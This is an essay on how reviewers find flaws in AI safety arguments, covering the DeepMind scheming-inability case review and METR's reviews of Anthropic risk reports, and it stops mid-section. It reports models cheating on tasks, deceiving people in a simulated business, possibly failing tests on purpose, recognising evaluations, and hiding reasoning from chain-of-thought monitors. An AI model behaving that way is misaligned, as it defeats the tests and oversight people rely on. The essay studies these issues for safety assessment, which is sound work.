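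The gain may also come from combining two readers' findings, not from either reader finding more. Two people who each find half of the defects could together find anything from half to all of them, depending on how much their lists overlap. A tester and an analyst look for different things, so their lists probably overlap less than those of two people with the same checklist. Combining different roles would still help a safety review team, whose members tend to find the same obvious flaws, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who works alone.

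### Do roles always win?

*On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists a series of experiments that favour perspective-based reading, including one with professional developers in 1996 and two replications of it. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) describes two experiments with mixed results, both on designs drawn in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams. Practitioners found more defects with roles than with checklists, and at a lower cost. Students found 69 per cent of defects with roles and 70 per cent with checklists, and their cost per defect was lower with checklists.

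Results for related techniques have not always replicated. In defect-based reading, each inspector follows a scenario built around one class of defect. Early experiments with students and then professionals found that it beat both checklists and ad hoc reading, but two later experiments with students did not. The researchers who ran the later experiments thought their students knew too little about the subject and had to learn too many new things at once. Another technique built its scenarios around a program's inputs, outputs and files. Its users found fewer defects on average than people reading ad hoc, though differences in experience may have affected that result.

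The scenario therefore seems to matter a lot. A good one probably works because the reader has to produce something, such as a test case, and can't do so without noticing what is missing. Much the same applies to reviewers who map an argument themselves.

A review team could easily try this on Model M. One reviewer would read as an engineer who has to repeat the company's tests, and would list everything needed to set them up. The list would include a plain chat window, and comparing that with the planned use would show that the tests left out M's tools. Another would read as a dishonest employee and list the quickest ways to do harm with M, which would probably include sending out confidential documents. A third would trace each number to its source and ask for the survey forms. The company wouldn't have to redraw its argument for any of these tasks.

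The Bosch developers had a specification for the code that they could assume was correct, and any departure from it was a defect. A reviewer of Model M has no such document to compare the safety argument with, so the size of the Bosch result may not carry over.

### Guidelines for known kinds of flaw

Instructions can also be much more specific than an ordinary checklist. *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (Tuma, Hosseini and colleagues, 2019) describes 19 flaws that make software designs insecure. For each flaw, it gives the parts of the design to examine and the questions to ask about them. To look for missing authentication, for example, the reviewer lists everyone who can reach valuable data and checks whether each of them has to prove their identity first.

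Three master's and three doctoral students used the catalogue on about 30 pages of documents describing a home monitoring system. On average, they found 50.4 per cent of the known flaws (recall), and 92.6 per cent of the flaws they reported were real (precision). Each student found about 24 flaws, missed about 23 and raised about two false alarms in roughly two and a half hours.

The experiment had no group without the guidelines, so it can't show how much they helped. The averages are rough because there were only six students. Precision was high, but the false-alarm rate is unknown because nobody counted the sound parts of the design that the students could have flagged.

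Tuma and colleagues recorded every complaint in the students' notes that the documents lacked information. The six students missed flaws 140 times between them, and in 39 of these cases they had noticed that something was missing but had not properly reported a flaw. If they had been able to question the designers and had then reported all 39, their recall would have risen from 50 to 64 per cent. A list of questions may therefore help an outside reviewer of an AI developer's argument more if someone at the company has to answer them.

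None of these experiments varied both the instructions and the format, so they don't show which matters more. One trial could test both by giving half the reviewers prose and half a diagram, then giving half of each group a role and the other half no instructions. Every reviewer would count towards both comparisons. If neither change alters the effect of the other, the 74 reviewers needed for a simple comparison of prose with diagrams would also be enough to detect an equally large benefit from roles.

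### How does eliminative argumentation work?

Checklists and roles tell people how to read. Eliminative argumentation, the method that QNX's engineers used when they recorded their doubts, instead builds the search for flaws into the argument. It has four steps:

1. State a claim.
2. List the reasons to doubt it, usually in the form "unless such-and-such is the case".
3. Try to remove each doubt with evidence or further argument, which may raise doubts of its own.
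4. Record every doubt that remains.

In an ordinary safety case, confidence comes from accumulating support. Here it comes from removing doubts, so a claim with plenty of evidence and one serious unanswered doubt is still in trouble. Part of the Model M argument might look like this:

- **Claim:** M cannot complete a week-long software project unaided.
  - **Doubt:** Unless M could do so with tools.
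    - *Remains:* M had no tools in any of the ten tests.
  - **Doubt:** Unless the testers stopped M too early.
    - *Removed:* the test logs show that M had as long as it wanted for every project.
  - **Doubt:** Unless M failed on purpose.
    - *Remains:* nobody has looked for signs of this.
  - **Doubt:** Unless somebody miscounted the engineers' survey.
    - *Remains:* a recount found only six "no" answers.

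The notation gives doubts their own kind of box, so it is easy to notice when none have been listed. But the method is an instruction to the analyst, and a reviewer could follow it by making notes on a prose report.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The most detailed published test of eliminative argumentation concerns the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. The system is meant to remove an unstable proton beam within 400 microseconds, before the beam damages the accelerator. A single beam can carry as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots.

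In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues describe how four people built an assurance case for this system from public papers and reports. Three were engineers at Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company that specializes in assurance cases, and one was a doctoral student. Because other people had designed the system, the four were closer to outside reviewers than QNX's engineers were. However, the company had audited parts of the system for CERN some years earlier, so the team started with some knowledge of it.

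The finished case has 506 boxes, 105 of them doubts. For instance, one claim is that a large graphite block will safely absorb the beam, and the doubt is that a very concentrated beam might overheat the block. The team removed this doubt by citing the block's heat limits and a rule that no experiment may start while the block is too hot.

The work took 91.9 working days. Viger and colleagues call this negligible compared with the ten years it took to build the collider and the roughly $200 million spent on the protection system. It would be a substantial amount of work for a reviewer who has a few weeks to check the risk report on a new AI model.

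At first, 15 of the 105 doubts seemed to have no adequate answer in the documents. Three senior CERN experts then answered five of the 15. They confirmed that the other ten were relevant and that the documents did not deal with them in detail.

Those ten show only gaps in the public documents the team had used, and CERN's engineers may have known about all of them. The five that the experts answered show that an outsider's objection often reflects missing information rather than a flaw in the system. Reviewers still need to know about both kinds, because a developer who can answer a doubt should put the answer in writing.

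Viger and colleagues also report 100 per cent precision and 94 per cent recall. Precision here means that the experts thought every doubt the team had marked as relevant was worth raising, not that each was a real flaw. Most already had good answers. The recall figure depends on the same experts noticing what was missing from a list they had just been given. They added only one completely new doubt, perhaps because the list was nearly complete or perhaps because reading it influenced their thinking. Any doubt that both groups overlooked does not count as a miss.

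The study had no comparison group, and Viger and colleagues say that comparing the method with others was outside its scope. Four capable people who spent three months on the same documents would have found gaps with almost any method. The company also has an interest in the result.

Each person worked on one part of the system, and the team later found six places where the argument for one part depended on another. All six were under doubts in the argument, which may be the most useful finding. For example, the claim that the absorbers can cope with stray particles depends on how densely packed the beam is, which a different part of the system monitors. Someone checking only whether each branch had evidence might have missed that connection.

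### What kinds of doubt turn up?

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts the doubts in six safety arguments, taken from ten papers, into seven kinds, including logical fallacies, problems of context and problems with the validity of evidence. The table pairs some of the paper's examples, which concern a small drone, with invented equivalents for Model M.

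| Kind of doubt | Drone | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy (hasty generalization) | Two one-minute flights used little power, so an eight-minute flight is safe | M failed ten projects, so it can never complete one |
| Context (monitoring) | Interference stops the battery reading from reaching the ground | The monitoring software doesn't record what M does on the web |
| Evidence (testing) | The wind tests did not include turbulent wind | The tests did not include tools |
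| Evidence (changing data) | The wind changes and the pilot doesn't notice | The company updates M after testing it |

Gohar and colleagues want reviewers to use the taxonomy as a checklist. It could well remind someone to ask about updates to the model, which few people would think of while reading about test results. But like other checklists, it comes from doubts that people have already written down, and Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that it may reinforce known patterns and miss new risks. That matters particularly for AI models, which can do things that drones and batteries can't, such as recognizing that they are being tested.

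Many of the examples also describe ways the machine could fail rather than mistakes in reasoning about it. "The battery falls out during the flight", for instance, belongs in an ordinary hazard analysis. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reports a similar point from Graydon, that a general search for doubts may be no substitute for a proper safety analysis. A reviewer who concentrates on imagining failures of Model M could still overlook that its tests covered a different set-up.

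### Can AI supply the doubts?

Writing doubts is slow, so researchers began asking language models to do it. In an early test, *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from the CERN case and from an argument about a drone's battery, with no other information about either system. The model fully reproduced more than half of the doubts that people had written, partly reproduced more than a third, and missed fewer than 15 per cent.

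GPT-3.5 also suggested five sensible doubts about the drone that the human analysts had not recorded, including that it might use extra power dodging birds. Other suggestions were repetitive or far-fetched. The model was weakest on hidden assumptions. One CERN claim relied on the unstated assumption that a signal at a particular frequency was the right one to monitor. A human analyst had questioned this, but GPT-3.5 did not.

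GPT-3.5 is now outdated, and current models would almost certainly do better. A newer model would not fix the experiment's limits, though. Gohar and colleagues measured how many of the doubts raised by humans the model reproduced, but not what share of its suggestions was worth a reviewer's time.

In 2024, some of the researchers from the CERN study had GPT-4 write a larger set of 172 doubts, 75 about a car's adaptive cruise control and 97 about the CERN system. Each doubt had to state what might be wrong, where in the argument the problem was, and why it mattered. Two human reviewers scored each part as 0 (missing or unusable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable).

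The scores were fairly good. Depending on the reviewer and the system, between 67 and 73 per cent of the doubts got full marks for explaining why the problem mattered, and hardly any got zero. But the two reviewers often gave full marks to different doubts. Rohlinger and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

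κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the cruise control, the reviewers gave the same "why" score to 42 of the 75 doubts, or 56 per cent. Both gave mostly 2s, so they would have agreed on about 57 per cent by chance, which puts kappa slightly below zero.

| Part of the doubt | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What might be wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where the problem lies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
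| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

Kappa tends to be low when nearly everything gets a similar score, so the reviewers may have agreed more than these figures suggest. Still, if two specialists can't agree on which doubts are well explained, a single reviewer's decision to dismiss a doubt is weak evidence against it.

Rohlinger and colleagues respond by training software to score the doubts, and report that it agreed with each reviewer better than the reviewers agreed with each other. However, they made this comparison mainly on doubts that the reviewers had scored differently, so agreement between the reviewers was bound to look poor. The software also can't identify which doubts point to real flaws, because it imitates the reviewers' scores and neither reviewer recorded that.

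Viger and colleagues report that engineers who used AI-generated doubts considered a wider range of problems and found the doubts helpful. This is encouraging for people writing safety arguments, but it doesn't show that a reviewer would catch more of the flaws in a finished one.

### Do instructions help AI reviewers too?

Yu and colleagues also varied the instructions in their study of AI reviewers, described earlier. They had four models review four assurance cases, one of Kelly's four review steps at a time, and ran each review five times with each of three prompts. One person scored the resulting 960 reviews from 1 (best) to 5. The table shows the average scores for two of the prompts, a bare request and step-by-step instructions with a worked example.

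| Model | Bare request | Steps and example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 |

Every model did better with fuller instructions, and the improvement was larger than most of the differences between models. But much of the improvement came from the models explaining their reviews more clearly. When they had to criticize the argument itself, their reviews averaged between 3.0 and 3.55 for usefulness even with full instructions, around the middle of the scale. Three of the four models were clearly more useful when checking the argument's form.

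Some of the models' objections were wrong. In a case about an infusion pump, two goals had the same label, and Gemini reported that neither had any evidence, though one did. The models also tended to object to cited documents that they hadn't been given. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they couldn't calculate hit rates or false-alarm rates. Human reviewers who use newer models will also have to decide which objections deserve an answer.

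### Do long lists of doubts help or distract?

Suppose an AI system gives a reviewer 100 doubts about a risk report, ten of which point to real flaws, and each takes 15 minutes to check. Checking them all would take 25 hours, including 22.5 hours on doubts that don't point to real flaws. That could be a good use of time in a review lasting several weeks, but it would take up all of a three-day review. These numbers are invented, though lists of this length are realistic, since the best AI reviewer in Litvak's test made 512 comments on ten papers.

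Generic doubts are the least useful. "The tests may not reflect real use" applies to almost every test report, so raising it doesn't help separate sound tests from flawed ones. A reviewer can check in a minute whether a specific doubt is true, such as "M had no command line in the tests but will have one in use."

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording each doubt, including who raised it and why, which part of the system it affects, in what conditions it applies, and what anyone has done about it. They argue that nobody can properly assess a doubt without knowing its reasoning and scope, and that poor records let people game an audit and create false confidence. The form looks sensible, but they have not yet tested it on users, and filling it in for 100 doubts would take a long time.

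A shorter version may be enough for a reviewer. The reviewer could ask the AI system to name the exact sentence it objects to and the fact that would settle each doubt, and ignore any doubt that lacks either. The team could then divide the remaining doubts by role, so that the person repeating the tests gets the doubts about testing and nobody has to check everything.

It probably also matters whether reviewers see a list of possible problems before or after they look for their own. CERN's experts saw the full list before they looked for gaps in it, so we can't know what they would have written without it. Reviewers of Model M could write down their own doubts before opening the AI system's list. They would lose nothing by waiting, and they could then start with the doubts that only the AI system had raised.

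## Did structure help the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming argument?

In 2026, a team of outsiders spent three months looking for flaws in one of Google DeepMind's safety arguments, first by simply reading it and then by using a structured method called Assurance 2.0. They found serious problems, but they had already noticed many of them on the first reading, which weakens the review as evidence for structured methods.

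### What was the argument?

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm through scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned aims) when used internally. The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth (the ability to get round oversight without arousing suspicion) and basic situational awareness (the ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment).
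- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both branches are true, the conclusion follows, so a reviewer has to attack one of them.

The first branch, which also appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), relies on a comparison with employees. The argument is that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people.

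The second branch relies on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In a typical awareness test, the model can't finish its task unless it notices that a configuration file is restricting it and edits the file. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that the model never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests, with 50 attempts at each. It did better on stealth, succeeding about 44 per cent of the time on a test called Decision Sabotage and 35 per cent on one called Oversight Pattern, which was similar to human performance.

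It is unclear whether Google DeepMind relied on this argument when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published summary of the model's safety tests cites the argument, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 calls its thresholds for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only". The reviewers chose to judge the argument as if it supported a deployment decision, which made their verdict harsher. A missing list of hazards is a serious gap in a deployment case but hardly a flaw in a research paper.

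### What did each step of the review find?

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review by six people who each worked about one day a week for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of full-time work for one person. They had backgrounds in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Robin Bloomfield, one of the creators of Assurance 2.0, helped design the review and write it up, so this was not a neutral test of the method. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the team.

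The reviewers began the structured analysis by checking the argument's scope, and found that it never defined "severe harm". Another Google DeepMind paper left the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers had to set their own threshold of a loss of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. "Internal deployment" was also unclear, because it could mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.

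The scope check also found a mismatch between the argument's diagram and its text. The top box claims that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", while the text mostly discusses harm through scheming and calls the model "almost certainly incapable" of it. This comparison was easy because the box states the claim in a single sentence. However, fitting the claim into a box might have removed its qualifications, though the reviewers understood that the broad wording was deliberate.

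Next, the team modelled the whole system that Google DeepMind might deploy, with eleven components including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. They objected that the tests covered only one of these, the language model itself. This objection resembles the problem of Model M's missing tools, but the team overstated it a little. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the tested model had extra software to help it plan and reflect, and that the awareness tests gave it files to edit. The tests did leave out other parts of a real deployment, such as memory that lasts between sessions, which could let a model gradually learn about its situation.

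The reviewers also described ways harm could occur without stealth or situational awareness. In one, an engineer gives a coding assistant too much access, a colleague approves a bad change, and businesses that depend on Google Cloud lose service. This counts against the broad claim in the diagram but not the narrower claim in the text, because no scheming is involved.

### Counterexamples and missing evidence

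One box in Google DeepMind's diagram contains the claim that people under ordinary oversight "cannot cause severe harm". The team searched for counterexamples and highlighted two:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into use. The code sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

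CrowdStrike refutes the claim as written. Knight Capital doesn't, at least by the team's own definition, because the loss was less than half of $1 billion. Both cases were honest mistakes that nobody was trying to hide from reviewers. Still, they show that one change can do enormous damage once it passes ordinary checks, so a scheming model might have to deceive its overseers only once. The team also mentions a trader at the French bank Société Générale who deliberately hid what he was doing, which is closer to the threat Google DeepMind had in mind.

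The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this claim. The reviewers looked for that evidence and found a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees, but no formal threat model, worked examples or case studies. For the claim about situational awareness, the diagram lists "expert consensus" and the paper cites two sources. One, by Cotra, supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some awareness but doesn't establish how much. The other, by Ngo and colleagues, also describes failures that need no awareness.

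This is probably the clearest example in the review of a diagram helping someone find a flaw. Reviewers knew from the labels what evidence to expect, so they could notice when it was missing. They still had to read the cited works to discover how little these supported the claim.

Two reviewers then went through the argument box by box, each taking one branch before criticizing the other's work. They listed 20 defeaters. Google DeepMind had already raised ten of these, and had also called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary", which is close to an eleventh. The reviewers had read the company's list, so the overlap can't be used to estimate how many flaws both sides missed.

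One of the new defeaters concerned the words "at least one" in the second branch. If a model could do severe harm with stealth alone, because its instructions happened to contain all the facts it needed, showing that it lacked situational awareness would not rule out that harm. The reviewers recommended that Google DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities.

### Did weighing the evidence help?

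Two team members also asked whether each test result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, as Assurance 2.0 recommends. They gave their ratings in words because they thought any numbers would be highly subjective. In their judgment, the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably do what these tests required, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

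They found that the process made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful", and they recommend it only if there is time. The exercise may have been more useful than this suggests. In the same analysis, they point out that nine of the eleven awareness tests are variations on editing a configuration file, which leaves about three distinct tests. Failing eight of the eleven is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears, for the same reason that entering one item of evidence ten times distorts an ACH matrix. Seeing this requires comparing the tests one by one, but not a formula.

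Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases. In the first, they argue that the tests can't establish that the model lacks the two abilities. In the second, they argue that Google DeepMind hasn't described its human oversight or shown that it works. In the third, they argue that nobody should deploy such a system on test results alone, without evidence about how the company manages safety.

Barrett and colleagues' objections are weaker than the counter-cases that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, because a counter-case argues for the opposite conclusion, while Barrett and colleagues argue only that Google DeepMind hasn't proved its own. Some of their objections are specific, such as that the model might have failed tests on purpose and that Google DeepMind did nothing to rule this out. Others apply to almost any AI safety argument, such as that testing a system from the outside can't show that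 its chance of failure is as low as one in a billion. That may be a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it doesn't help anyone tell a strong argument based on tests from a weak one.

### How much did the first reading find?

Barrett and colleagues credit the structured method with revealing important concerns, but an appendix to their paper makes this harder to believe. Before the structured analysis began, all six reviewers had separately read the argument and written down their doubts. Their combined notes already contained many of the concerns the team later developed, and the team could already see that the safety case was incomplete.

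Combining the notes probably mattered a lot, because a team can cover an argument well on a first reading even if no single member does.

The first reading wasn't a clean comparison, though, because the reviewers had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before. They may have noticed undefined terms and unsupported steps because they had just learned to look for them, in which case the method helped before anyone formally applied it.

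The document was also structured from the start, and the reviewers had Google DeepMind's diagram of its claims and evidence during the first reading. Only their way of reading was unstructured at that stage, so comparing the two stages can't show whether a diagram is better than prose.

The paper also can't show how much the structured analysis added, because that stage came second and lasted six weeks. It doesn't include the reviewers' original notes or the number of doubts in them.

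At the end of the project, the team went back to the first list and found four significant points that the structured analysis had not developed:

- The argument is about whether the model can scheme, and says little about whether it tends to.
- It treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have part of it.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
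- It is unclear whether this is an inability argument (the model could not do the harm even if it tried) or a control argument (safeguards would stop it).

The team says it might have developed these points with more time. Parts of the second and third appear elsewhere in the review, where the team describes situational awareness as a matter of degree and questions how well oversight works. The first and fourth are about the kind of argument Google DeepMind was making. Reviewers who work through a diagram one box at a time may lose sight of doubts like these because the doubts don't belong to any particular box. This explanation is a guess, but a review team can guard against the problem with little effort by returning to its first notes halfway through instead of at the end.

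### What happened to the fourth doubt?

The question of inability or control came up again in August 2026, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues imagined a company, RobotCorp, that wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people, and examined whether RobotCorp could reuse Google DeepMind's argument.

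They concluded that the argument was of limited use to RobotCorp. RobotCorp could not accept losses above $10 million, a hundredth of the threshold the first team had assumed for severe harm. The argument also assumed Google DeepMind's own oversight, so they thought it could be called a control argument. A company that buys the model doesn't get that oversight, so one of the doubts the structured analysis had left undeveloped was among the most important for a customer.

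The authors also expect that inability arguments will probably stop working as the most capable models improve. Reviewers will then have to assess safeguards, which depend heavily on how a particular company uses the model.

The follow-up produced a better example of a structured step finding an omission. The team compared RobotCorp's draft safety case with British government guidance on employees who harm their own organization, and found that the draft had not considered whether the AI might influence staff or help somebody else get access to the company's systems. A reviewer could make the same comparison with a safety argument written in prose.

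### Can someone approve a safety case without understanding it?

The follow-up is mainly about people who use safety cases to make decisions. AI can now produce documents that look coherent, and companies are under pressure to decide quickly, so a good safety case no longer shows that anyone understands it. Barrett and colleagues therefore want decision-makers to write down what they understand, what they are taking on trust, and whether the gaps matter to the decision. They would then take tests of whether they can explain the argument, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it.

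Four people tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. The work led them to change the question from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether it should first pay for more safeguards and evidence. It also led them to admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had worked on themselves. One participant, playing the decision-maker, worried that a well-built argument could "produce the feeling of understanding faster than the understanding actually arrives".

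The researchers also sketched how the method would apply to a claim of the opposite kind. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with current techniques would wipe out humanity. The researchers divided this into four claims that must all be true:

1. Current techniques can produce superintelligence.
2. Its goals would not be compatible with human survival.
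3. It would overpower human oversight.
4. Humanity would not get a second chance.

Yudkowsky and Soares also call for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The researchers point out that this proposal needs two more claims, that a treaty is the best way to avoid the catastrophe and that governments need to act now. They think the book argues for these two claims far less fully.

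Setting out an argument this way can therefore expose gaps whether its conclusion is alarming or reassuring. But this was only a sketch, without a statement of understanding, and an ordinary reader of the book might have noticed the same gaps.

Unfortunately, nobody took the tests designed for RobotCorp either, two of which used planted errors. In one, an expert would put two or three errors into an analysis of the system without telling the decision-maker how many there were. To pass, the decision-maker would have to find and explain all the errors, but would not be penalized for well-argued false alarms. This would be a useful check on one person, but a trial comparing formats would need about the 34 reviewers per group estimated earlier.

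### Was it the review, the expertise or the format?

The case for external review is the strongest of the three. Google DeepMind had listed many of its argument's weaknesses but still expected it to hold in the near future. The outside reviewers added several more, including the missing evidence about employee oversight and the similarity of the awareness tests. They had no stake in the argument's success, although they had some interest in using their chosen method to find flaws.

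Judging how many of their objections were right is harder, because the paper contains no point-by-point reply from Google DeepMind. Some of the doubts may have simple answers, as some of those about the Large Hadron Collider did. The reviewers also had to work out the system's design and likely hazards for themselves. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for this information before continuing.

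Expertise seems to have helped, but the evidence is thin. Barrett and colleagues report that reviewers with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance noticed more on the first reading. They give no figures, and six reviewers are too few to separate the effects of each kind of experience. Since all six had just covered the same introduction to the method, the difference suggests that a short course in structured review does not replace knowledge of the subject.

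The review can't show whether the format helped, because nobody reviewed the same argument without a diagram. The diagram probably helped the team divide up the work, attach each objection to a particular claim and notice missing evidence. Future teams could learn more with very little extra work by publishing each member's notes from the first reading and recording which later step produced each new objection. Readers could then at least count the objections the structured analysis added and check whether they were any good.

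## What did METR find in Anthropic's risk reports, and what could no reader have found?

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming argument had little contact with the company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had much more contact with Anthropic when it reviewed three of that company's arguments about risk between 2025 and 2026. It found weak reasoning in all three, partly by reading and partly by asking questions. But nobody could have learned from the documents that Anthropic had left a safeguard against biological weapons switched off for tens of thousands of people.

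### How does METR rate an argument?

Anthropic's risk reports divide the case into numbered claims and "risk pathways", meaning routes by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), each main claim gets a row in a table and three separate ratings:

- analytical rigour, or how well the reasoning supports the claim
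- adequacy of information, or whether Anthropic explains its evidence clearly and leaves no gaps that it could easily fill
- agreement, or whether METR thinks that evidence from the report or elsewhere strongly supports the claim

METR also lists its objections and grades each as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the main conclusion. A critical issue probably affects that conclusion.

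In the Model M example, METR might give a poor rating for rigour to the claim that M cannot complete a week-long project, because the company tested M without its tools. METR could still agree with the claim if it had run its own tests with tools and M had failed those too.

### What did METR's questions reveal about Opus 4?

The first of the three arguments was a trial run for reports that Anthropic's safety policy might later require. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. They considered nine pathways, such as sabotaging safety research and poisoning the training data of future models. They also made three general claims about Claude Opus 4:

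1. It is unreliable at very complex tasks.
2. It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks when it takes on complex tasks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

METR agreed with the conclusion and the first claim, and mostly agreed with the other two. It could make several of its objections just by reading carefully. For example, Anthropic had cited the model's weakness against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads) as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR thought the weakness had little to do with the model's ability to carry out such plans. Giving a reason that doesn't suit the claim, as Anthropic did here, was the most common kind of fallacy in Greenwell and colleagues' count.

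METR also found the phrase "complex tasks" too vague. Deciding to behave well during a test may be so simple that a model can do it without writing down any reasoning, in which case the second claim doesn't rule it out. METR couldn't tell which evidence mattered most, and suggested that Anthropic state which results would have changed the conclusion had they been different. A diagram might not have solved this, because an arrow from evidence to a claim doesn't show whether the claim would still hold without that evidence.

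METR made its most important discovery by sending Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on, and asking the company to confirm or deny each one. Several assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalizes bad intentions in that reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing them down, which makes monitoring the reasoning less useful. Anthropic first replied that there had been a negligible amount of such training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

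A reader of the draft could have suspected this pressure but couldn't have confirmed it. The checklist is also a structured format, but it structures the reviewer's questions instead of the author's argument. It worked because someone at the company had to answer those questions, then answer them again in more detail.

METR had limited means of checking the answers. It arranged to interview employees who had not seen what Anthropic had written, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up its training helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability, but METR couldn't verify them directly. The review therefore depended on Anthropic's staff being honest and knowing the facts.

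An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had fixed or answered many of the others before publication. This was good for the report, but the published list doesn't show how many flaws the reviewers found in the argument they first received. Anyone studying how well METR detects flaws would need the drafts.

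### Why was METR uncertain about Opus 4.6?

METR (2026) published two versions of its next review in March. The first covers Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 as METR received it on 11 February, and the second covers a revised report of 3 March. The table compares the second version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, with the 2025 review. The totals are counts of the entries in METR's tables.

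| | Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Opus 4.6 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims rated | 16 | 15 |
| METR agrees | 14 | 10 |
| METR mostly agrees | 2 | 4 |
| METR is uncertain | 0 | 1 |
| Claims with a significant issue of rigour | 3 | 7 |
| Claims with a significant issue of information | 3 | 0 |

METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its alignment assessment. METR's main worry was evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Much of the assessment used artificial scenarios, including honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave. A model that recognized these scenarios might behave well in them even if its goals were misaligned, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of alignment. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often the model recognized tests and how much this changed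 its behaviour.

METR also drew on evidence from outside the report. On its own software tasks, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which its predecessor did, although it hadn't used identical methods for the two models. Other researchers had seen Opus 4.6 deceive people in a simulated vending business. Anthropic's assessment had missed some of the bad behaviour METR knew about, so METR thought the assessment might have missed other kinds too.

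Dividing the case into claims was useful here because Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight pathways relied on the alignment assessment. When METR found the assessment weak, it could mark down all three. The rise from three to seven in the table therefore partly reflects the same weakness counted several times, not seven separate mistakes.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this with the system card, Anthropic's published description of the model and its tests, where Anthropic reported that three employees had originally called this likely and two had called it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic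 followed up with them. METR couldn't tell how much the follow-up had pressured them.

Anyone could have noticed this by reading both documents, but a diagram of the risk report alone would have shown only the final result, "0 of 16".

METR found one omission because it could compare the new report with its predecessor. In 2025, Anthropic had listed the conditions that had to stay true for its assessment to apply to later models. One was that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, because weaker safeguards there might give the model more chances to do harm. The new report left this condition out.

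### How much depended on private answers?

METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, and some of its requests led to several rounds of messages. The answers changed its findings in different ways:

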